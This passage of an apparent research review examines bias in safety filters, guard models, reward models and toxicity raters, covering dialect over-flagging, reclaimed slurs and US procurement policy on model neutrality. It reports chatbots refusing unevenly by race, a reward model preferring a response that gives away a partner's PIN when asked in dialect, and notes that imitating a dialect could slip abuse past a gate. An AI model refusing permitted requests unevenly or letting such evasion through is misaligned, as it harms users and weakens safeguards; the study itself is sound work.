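| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (a small open classifier) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
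| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The first five filters target harmful text, and each removed the largest share from one of the two groups of women. The paper concludes that filters reduce harmful content but also make vulnerable groups less visible. The effect of a single pass is small. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering and 21.2 percent after filtering with the Shutterstock list, which had the largest effect of the five. A drop of this size would matter mainly in a loop that filters and retrains many times.

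Part of the gap again reflects what the texts were about. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it was not among the top five before filtering. Other removals were plainly mistakes, since the five Hatebase terms that matched most often included "married to" and "of white".

The last two filters in the table, which are meant to select well-written text, removed more mentions of men. They are poor substitutes for a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 percent of all sentences but about 90 percent of those the other filters had flagged as harmful, which slightly raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text.

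### Why a second gate repeats the first one's errors

Developers often filter the training data and then add a guard to the finished chatbot. Using both protects against errors only if the two systems make different ones. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of systems with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

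| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---:|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Shutterstock list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Shutterstock list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Shutterstock list and Llama Guard 3 | 0.25 |

Two modern guard models agreed to a striking degree with a list of sexual words that cannot take context into account, but their verdicts were only weakly related to those of the other three filters. Llama Guard's verdicts differ partly because it is designed to detect different harms. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two thirds of its "unsafe" verdicts were for intellectual property or privacy.

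Kappa doesn't distinguish shared errors from shared successes, and some of the agreement here must be on harmless text, because the students would have kept so many of the flagged sentences. Suppose each of two gates flags 10 percent of harmless texts. The second gate flags only 10 percent of the first one's false alarms if their errors are independent, but 64 percent if their kappa on harmless text is 0.6.

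If a text has to pass both gates, the overlap lowers the share of harmless texts stopped from 19 percent to 13.6 percent. But if the operator uses the second gate to review the first one's decisions, it will repeat nearly two thirds of the first one's mistakes.

The older classifiers overlap unevenly. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, profanity-check flagged about 90 percent of the 459 sentences that Perspective flagged, so adding Perspective would have stopped only about 46 more. But profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. The filters' descriptions are almost identical, so an operator can only learn how much they overlap by running both on the same text.

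### African American English in training data

Word lists remove AAE at a much higher rate than other text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of C4 with and without filtering by the Shutterstock word list. Filtering reduced the whole corpus by about 8 percent, from 395 to 365 million documents, but reduced the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as AAE by 37 percent, from about 447,000 to 281,000. It also changed the mix of dialect features. Sentences without a form of "be", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering and much less common afterward.

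The team then tested 16 newer filters that score documents for language, toxicity or quality. Given equal numbers of web documents in AAE and white-aligned English, 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove the AAE documents. This matches what Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues found when they detoxified generators, and suggests that the problem begins before training.

However, the dialect classifier is a weak point. The team asked three native speakers of AAE to check a sample of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled as AAE. Where the classifier was at least 90 percent confident, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23 percent of documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The test of the 16 filters used a different corpus but the same classifier, so some filters may have been rejecting keyword spam rather than the dialect.

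A further test used recorded conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics known to contain AAE. Most of the filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 of the 16 scored tweets above lyrics. The high scores for conversations help little, because the web contains few transcripts of everyday speech. The AAE in web training data comes mostly from lyrics and social media posts, and filtering can't add the speech that is missing.

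The word list did remove some text that the native speakers considered offensive. They judged 29 percent of the AAE documents that passed the filter inappropriate for a language model to generate, and the share was higher without the list. They agreed little about which documents were inappropriate. More AAE in a corpus is therefore not automatically better, and speakers of the dialect may want different things from it.

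### Five dialects and three image-prompt filters

Translating the same prompt into several dialects avoids comparing texts with different content. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used GPT-5.4 to translate each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image-generation prompts into AAE, Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. They ran all versions through three filters that check prompts before an image is generated: NSFW-T, an open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which measures how closely a prompt resembles a set of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

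In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmless prompts that the filter flagged, and the second is the percentage of harmful prompts that it caught.

| Prompt language | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard American English | 15.6 / 71.6 | 3.8 / 37.3 | 0.2 / 30.0 |
| AAE | 32.4 / 88.1 | 8.1 / 52.4 | 0.1 / 26.9 |
| Chicano English | 43.8 / 76.1 | 2.8 / 45.2 | 0.2 / 28.2 |
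| Singaporean English | 21.3 / 74.1 | 8.6 / 41.9 | 0.3 / 28.5 |
| Indian English | 15.7 / 69.4 | 1.3 / 34.6 | 0.2 / 29.8 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0 / 73.2 | 6.5 / 41.7 | 0.2 / 25.4 |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in AAE twice as often as in standard English, and in Chicano English almost three times as often. OpenAI's service, by contrast, rarely flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed more harmful ones in AAE and Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues also count LatentGuard's higher detection rate in AAE as over-flagging, though the filter is meant to catch harmful prompts. For AAE, both NSFW-T and LatentGuard behaved as if their thresholds were lower, flagging more harmful prompts and more harmless ones.

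To check whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar spelling, the team added enough random typos to the standard prompts to change each prompt's numerical representation as much as the dialect version had. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point. In one example, a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

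The AAE version of that prompt also described the boy as "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". GPT-5.4 had changed the grammar and added slang, and the classifier may have reacted to "sick". No native speakers checked the translations. Kim and colleagues had another model translate the prompts back and found that the meaning was preserved, but this doesn't show that anyone would write them that way. The results are good evidence that the filters react to these wordings, but weaker evidence about how they treat real speakers.

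The team also tried to fix the problem by retraining the kind of model that NSFW-T is based on. When all the training prompts were in standard English, the false positive rate in the dialects differed from the rate in standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When 1 percent of the training prompts were in the dialects, the difference fell to about 0.1 points.

This result is encouraging but probably too optimistic. The same model had translated the training and test prompts, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the classifier could have learned to tell the datasets apart. Its accuracy was close to 100 percent, which real filters don't achieve. Developers would still do well to add some harmless dialect text to the training data, preferably written by people who speak the dialect.

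### Reward models that prefer mainstream English

A system that ranks drafts can disfavour a dialect without flagging anything. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, the kind of model that scores drafts in best-of-N and in BiasFilter. They used a set of rules to translate 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse response to each, into African American English (AAE). On average, the models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often in AAE. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

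Some of the errors concerned safety. When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was written in mainstream English, one reward model ranked the response that refused above the one that gave the number. It reversed that ranking when the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of a response higher than its AAE translation, with a large average gap of 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in AAE, every model scored mainstream responses higher. A best-of-N loop using such a model would probably output very little AAE.

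The evidence that reward models score African American English (AAE) lower is much weaker for text that people wrote. On 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and mainstream equivalents, mostly from Twitter, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no clear difference. However, the Twitter texts had no prompts, and reward models are built to score responses to prompts. The evidence therefore comes largely from rule-based machine translations, which AAE speakers had rated only moderately natural, so the models may have given them lower scores for awkward writing. Nobody has yet repeated the test with natural responses.

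### Reclaimed slurs and personal stories

Some harmless text is easy to misjudge because it contains the same words as abuse. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight current systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each slur was reclaimed, meaning the group used it for itself with pride or affection. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. As a group, models built for moderation did no better than general ones.

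Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt had little effect. It changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix such errors by writing a better policy. The comparison also puts the systems at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the community members were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, information a gate usually lacks. Three of the guards didn't classify language as reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang counted their "unsafe" verdicts as "derogatory".

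Even text without slurs can trigger a false alarm. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a writer says that coming out to their parents was the hardest and most freeing thing they ever did. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged the sentence, while Gemma 2 9B did not.

### Harm that the gate misses

A filter can also fail a group by letting through abuse of its members. A filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on an audit that counted only false alarms. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, using about five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that opposed hate, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. But they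 missed a lot of hate that avoided such words, especially when aimed at LGBTQIA+ people.

Changing the threshold can't solve both problems, because a filter strict enough to catch the coded hate would also block more coming-out stories. To solve both, the classifier would have to rely less on the names of groups and more on what the text says about them.

Disabled people seem to get particularly weak protection. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), toxicity classifiers gave ableist comments an average score of 2.46, while disabled people gave the same comments 7.07. The classifiers also gave non-ableist comments lower scores than disabled people did, so part of the gap may come from the classifiers scoring lower in general. Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar weakness in chatbots. The highest rate of harmful responses for any group in their audit was 9 percent, from Airavata,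 a model developed for Hindi, on toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities.

Word lists protect only the groups whose abuse they cover. The Hatebase list flagged 3.5 percent of sentences about transgender people and 5.7 percent of those about cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of anti-transgender terms on the list. The list would also let through much of the abuse aimed at transgender people, even though its lower flag rate could look like lenient treatment.

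Dialect can also hide harm. OpenAI's moderation service caught 31.9 percent of Kim and colleagues' harmful prompts in standard German but only 24.1 percent in Bavarian. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two chatbots refused more often when users said they were Black but hardly ever when the request was in AAE, and that the answers to dialect speakers were more negative in tone. An auditor who tested only prompts that stated the user was Black would conclude that the chatbots were too cautious with Black users and miss that they were less careful with people who write in the dialect.

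## Whose judgments the classifiers learn

A toxicity classifier learns from labels that people gave to comments, so some of the differences between groups in the audits may begin with the raters. A rater's opinion goes through several steps before it affects a gate:

1. Someone writes instructions that define the harm. Welbl and colleagues adapted Perspective's instructions, which offer four labels: very toxic, toxic, not sure and not toxic.
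2. Several people, often three to five, label each text.
3. The developer combines their labels, often by majority vote.
4. The classifier learns to predict the combined label from the text.
5. The operator sets a threshold.

If one of three raters calls a comment toxic, a majority vote labels it harmless, and the training data doesn't show that anyone disagreed. A soft label would record the share of raters who called the comment toxic, here 0.33.

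Welbl and colleagues trained their output filter on soft labels and set its threshold at 0.01. If the filter's scores exactly matched the share of raters who would call a text toxic, the threshold would determine how many raters had to object for the filter to reject it. At 0.01, anything more than 1 percent would be enough. At 0.5, it would take a majority, and at 0.8, more than four in five.

Raters disagree often enough for these choices to matter. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that raters disagreed on 48.7 percent of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. The vote on those 405 posts decides whether they are stopped only if the gate stops hate speech but allows offensive posts.

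### Raters and African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that a pattern in raters' labels carried over to a classifier's predictions. They used two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), as estimated by a statistical model, the more often raters had labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first collection) or abusive (0.35 in the second).

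The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The last two rows of the table come from a separate set of tweets that nobody had rated for toxicity.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-offensive tweets that the first classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Non-abusive tweets that the second classifier called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive", first classifier | 38.7% | 18.5% |
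| Average probability of "abusive", second classifier | 24.6% | 11.4% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE (94.3 percent) than on white-aligned English (87.5 percent). Raters had probably called most of the AAE tweets in that collection offensive, so a classifier that did the same usually matched them. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

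The false positive rates could also be too low, because the crowdworkers' labels served as the correct answers. If raters wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier gave it the same label, the test counted the classifier's label as correct. The comparison on unrated tweets avoids this problem but assumes that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in the other. Sap and colleagues also compared tweets by users who had reported their own race, which doesn't require guessing the dialect. The first classifier gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0 percent average probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5 percent for tweets by white users.

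In a further experiment, new raters judged 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. Raters without extra information answered that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5 percent of the time. This fell to 33.1 percent when raters saw the dialect and 30.1 percent when they were told to consider race. Raters also said whether the tweet offended them personally, and "yes" answers fell from 26.9 to 18.0 percent with the race instructions. Showing the dialect made no statistically significant difference to these answers.

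### Raters' beliefs matter more for some texts than others

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how the labels people give vary with who they are. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing, with no overlap. One of the anti-Black posts was "I don't get government benefits just for being white".

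The table shows how three attitudes correlated with ratings of offensiveness. A negative number means that people who held the attitude more strongly rated the posts less offensive.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Swearing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | not significant | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | not significant | 0.25 |

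Racist beliefs were linked to large differences in how people rated anti-Black posts, accounting for about 26 percent of the variation between raters, based on the squared correlation. The link was much weaker for posts in African American English (AAE). People with stronger racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation.

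In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative raters found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist. Many of these posts also contained swearwords or slurs, so the raters may not have been reacting to the dialect itself.

White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. This complicates the usual explanation that white crowdworkers mislabel a dialect they don't know, and suggests that hiring more Black raters would not be enough to correct the labels. But the first study used only five AAE posts, none with swearwords, and people may disagree more about other examples.

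The team also compared Perspective's scores with the raters' racism ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance. This is too little evidence to conclude that Perspective had learned racist beliefs, but it doesn't support the idea that its scores mainly reflected the views of anti-racist raters.

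### Raters in other countries

In *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), volunteers relabelled existing datasets through a website that showed them how their answers compared with those of other people and an AI system. The full study collected 16,299 labels from 1,096 people in 87 countries. For hate speech, 484 people gave 5,005 labels to 300 posts from the Dynahate dataset. The team correlated each demographic group's average label for each post with the dataset's original labels and with the scores of several classifiers.

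The original Dynahate labels correlated at 0.70 with the judgments of people from English-speaking countries, but at 0.32 to 0.47 with those of people from the other eight regions. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

However, much of the regional gap could come from the number of labels. People from English-speaking countries supplied about 13 labels per post, while most other regions supplied fewer than one, and an average of 13 opinions is much more stable than a single opinion. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k labels, where a is the agreement between individual raters:

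reliability = k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

The expected correlation is proportional to the square root of the reliability. When a is 0.40, as measured for the English-speaking group, reliability is 0.90 with 13 labels and 0.40 with one. Even if people in another region held exactly the same views, having one label instead of 13 would lower that region's correlation from 0.70 to about 0.47.

The difference between native and non-native English speakers is more convincing. The correlation was 0.70 for native speakers and 0.46 for non-native speakers, who supplied more than three labels per post. By the same calculation, the correlation would fall only to between 0.55 and 0.62, so a real difference probably remains.

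Perspective showed no such gap, with correlations of 0.33 for native speakers and 0.32 for non-native speakers. Among ethnic groups, the correlation was lowest for white people, at 0.29. The study is therefore better evidence about whose views the Dynahate labels reflect than about whose views Perspective reflects.

More recent research confirms that people disagree within countries as well as between them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) measured agreement between raters with a version of kappa for more than two people. Agreement averaged 0.47 across languages, ranging from 0.36 to 0.65, and 0.57 across English-speaking countries.

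But some errors don't reflect a dispute about values. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful texts above harmless ones that looked similar. One English pair is "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights."

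The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The texts in these tests have a fairly clear meaning, so most of the failures are probably plain mistakes that speakers of the language would recognise.

### Judge models and written principles

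A developer can prompt a judge model instead of collecting labels, but the judge has its own standard. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) used language models to label 1.76 million comments from Singapore's online communities that mentioned eleven social groups. The models produced different estimates of how much hate the comments contained, so the study treats the total as poorly defined and gives only a range. Comparisons between groups were more reliable. An operator who switches judge models may change the rejection rate without intending to change the policy.

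Written principles let readers see part of the standard. One of Ur Raheem's principles was "Do not reinforce gender-based stereotypes about roles, abilities, or character traits". What counts as reinforcing a stereotype still depends on the model. Calling one surgeon "him" could count because readers expect surgeons to be men, or it could be an ordinary statement about one person.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge in that experiment, scored "him" far below "her" and "them", in line with the first view. A reasonable argument for this is that if the generator nearly always makes surgeons male, favouring "her" counters a known skew and shows readers a female surgeon they would otherwise not have seen.

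Preferring "her" is hard to defend as a general rule, however. The opening doesn't give the surgeon's sex, so "her" is no more accurate than "him", and always choosing "her" would replace one skew with another. Always using "them" would avoid choosing a sex but would also stop the generator from portraying women as surgeons.

It would be fairer to score "him" and "her" equally in a single text and correct any skew across many outputs. The right proportion of each depends on the use. Equal numbers might suit short stories, while a description of a real hospital should match its staff.

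### One standard or several

People who favour one common standard can cite the findings on raters' beliefs. If protection from anti-Black abuse depends on who rates the posts, raters with racist beliefs will weaken it. A common written standard is meant to give every target of abuse the same protection wherever they live. It also lets writers know in advance what the filter will block and gives auditors something to measure against. The UK government's *LLM Bias*, a guide to managing bias in language models, recommends that organisations record the reasons for each threshold, the trade-offs they considered and who approved it.

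Annotators who share a definition may still apply it unevenly, though. The crowdworkers who labelled the two tweet collections in the 2019 study had detailed definitions, but they labelled tweets in African American English "offensive" and "abusive" more often.

Others want the affected communities to set the standard, because both kinds of error harm them and they understand the language best. Santy and colleagues give the example of "presstitute", an insult used in India that combines "press" and "prostitute", which a team that started from American examples might never include. They argue that not every language technology has to work for everyone, and that specialised datasets and models designed to serve underrepresented groups are very valuable.

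Members of the same community disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing a slur that targets their own group, with 100 posts for each of the three slurs. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

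Only 21 people completed the task, and the team recruited them through professional groups for AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities. They also saw the posts without the surrounding conversation, so some of the disagreement may reflect guesses about what the writer meant. But the result is enough to show that belonging to the same group doesn't guarantee agreement on a single correct label. A community that sets its own standard still needs a way to settle disputes, and a majority vote would again override some members' judgments.

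### The objection that fairness filters are political

Some critics argue that fairness filters impose a progressive viewpoint, and there is evidence for this. Sap and colleagues (2021) note that the creators of some hate-speech datasets chose crowdworkers for their liberal ideology. A judge that lowers a text's score for calling a surgeon "him" also enforces a contested idea of fairness, and users may have no way of knowing that it changed the text.

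President Trump adopted this argument in his executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. The unequal treatment in the second example would also be unfair under most definitions of fairness.

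The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which prohibits manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

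The order covers only government purchasing and does not ban toxicity filters. But its description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could plausibly cover a loop that changed every male surgeon to a female one. It also counts the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, which places it on one side of the dispute. Brookings, a think tank, has questioned what freedom from ideological dogmas would mean in practice.

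The Office of Management and Budget issued the instructions to agencies in a December 11 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) followed with a letter on the principles.

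Agencies must request basic documents for every language model they buy, including the acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They may also ask which outputs the vendor's moderation and safety filters restrict, how the vendor tested for bias, and whether a reseller added its own classifiers. The memo sets no minimum score for models. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

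In practice, the policy relies heavily on disclosure. Disclosure would be useful under any of the competing standards, because a buyer can't judge the standard of fairness built into a filter without knowing what the filter blocks. But disclosure doesn't determine which outputs are neutral.

### Should a model produce reclaimed slurs?

Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that their raters received no information about dialect or race, and that some may not have known that African Americans reclaim racist terms and use them safely. They defend their approach by arguing that the raters were judging text from a language model, which has no group identity. They therefore don't consider it safe for generated text to include reclaimed slurs, even if members of the group can use them safely. They add that this approach would be wrong for some applications.

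The argument is persuasive for a chatbot speaking in its own voice. The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends partly on who says it, and a chatbot can't truthfully claim to belong to the group the slur targets. Chance and colleagues asked annotators to judge each post twice, once as if its author belonged to the group and once as if not. Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments that assumed an outsider for two of the three slurs. This is a defect in a tool that moderates people's posts, but it may suit a filter on a chatbot's own output.

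But people who use reclaimed slurs still need the system to work for them. They may ask it to summarise song lyrics, correct the spelling in a message to a friend, or write dialogue for a character. In these tasks the wording reflects someone else's voice, which a filter can't detect from the output alone. Most African American English also contains no slurs, so a rule against reclaimed slurs doesn't justify rejecting the dialect's grammar or misunderstanding prompts written in it.

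The argument also doesn't justify removing reclaimed slurs from training data. The people who wrote those texts do have an identity, and a model trained without examples of a word's friendly use will probably misinterpret it. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which four hate-speech detectors recognised reclaimed slurs as harmless only about 18 to 40 percent of the time, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They suggest that the detectors' training data contained many examples of friendly swearing and few of friendly slurs. An operator could therefore keep such text in the training data, stop the chatbot from using these words in its own voice, and allow them when the user supplied the text or asked for a quotation.

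### Testing the remedies

Telling raters a tweet's likely dialect has the best direct evidence, since it reduced the share of AAE tweets they considered offensive. It is less clear whether this made the labels more accurate, because the sample deliberately included tweets from every category of toxicity, and raters may have become more lenient towards real abuse as well as harmless tweets. Some may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so it doesn't show how much one would improve. The method adds little to the cost of labelling, but it needs a reliable way to identify dialect, and the automatic dialect classifier in the C4 audit was often wrong.

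Keeping annotators' disagreement in the labels preserves minority judgments that a majority vote would discard. Santy and colleagues and Sap and colleagues (2021) both recommend this, but neither group tested whether it makes a classifier fairer. Welbl and colleagues trained their filter on soft labels but didn't compare it with one trained on majority votes.

Soft labels also require more raters. Suppose 30 percent of all potential raters would call a comment toxic. With three raters, the recorded share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, and a majority will call the comment toxic about 22 percent of the time by chance. Thirty raters would give a much better estimate at ten times the cost. Even a precise share doesn't show who objected. If the 30 percent includes nearly everyone the comment insults, an operator might want to give their view more weight, which is possible only if the dataset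 records who gave each label. Collecting that information reduces the raters' privacy.

Separate thresholds for different dialects can help when a classifier ranks texts well but scores one dialect too high. NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter in the dialect audit, flagged a larger share of both harmful and harmless prompts in AAE than in standard English. A higher threshold for AAE could bring both rates closer to those for standard English. It would also let more harmful text through, and Sabadin and colleagues warn that speakers of the dialect would lose protection as a result. Where a classifier's ranking is close to chance, as in Arabic, changing the threshold can't correct the ranking.

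The operator also has to decide what the thresholds should equalise across dialects. A gate with equal error rates stops a larger share of the texts in whichever dialect contains more harmful text, and equalising those shares would make the error rates unequal. The UK government's guide acknowledges that such measures often conflict and leaves the choice to each organisation. Separate thresholds also require the operator to identify the dialect of every text, and someone could imitate a dialect with a more lenient threshold to get abuse past the gate.

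A classifier can read a policy at run time instead of learning one fixed standard during training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes a written policy from the operator along with the text to classify. Two communities could therefore use the same model with different rules, and either could change its rules without collecting new labels.

The evidence that models follow such policies is mixed. Written rules greatly reduced GPT-4o's false alarms on one dataset of social media posts, but definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use barely changed the decisions of the systems that Chance and Chang tested. A model may apply a rule well when the task is only to detect that a writer is rejecting a stereotype, and still fail when the rule depends on usage that was rare in its training data. Reasoning about a policy also takes more computation than running a small classifier, and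 a loop repeats that computation at every check. Before relying on a policy, an operator would need to test it on texts labelled by the people it affects, including texts on which those people disagree.
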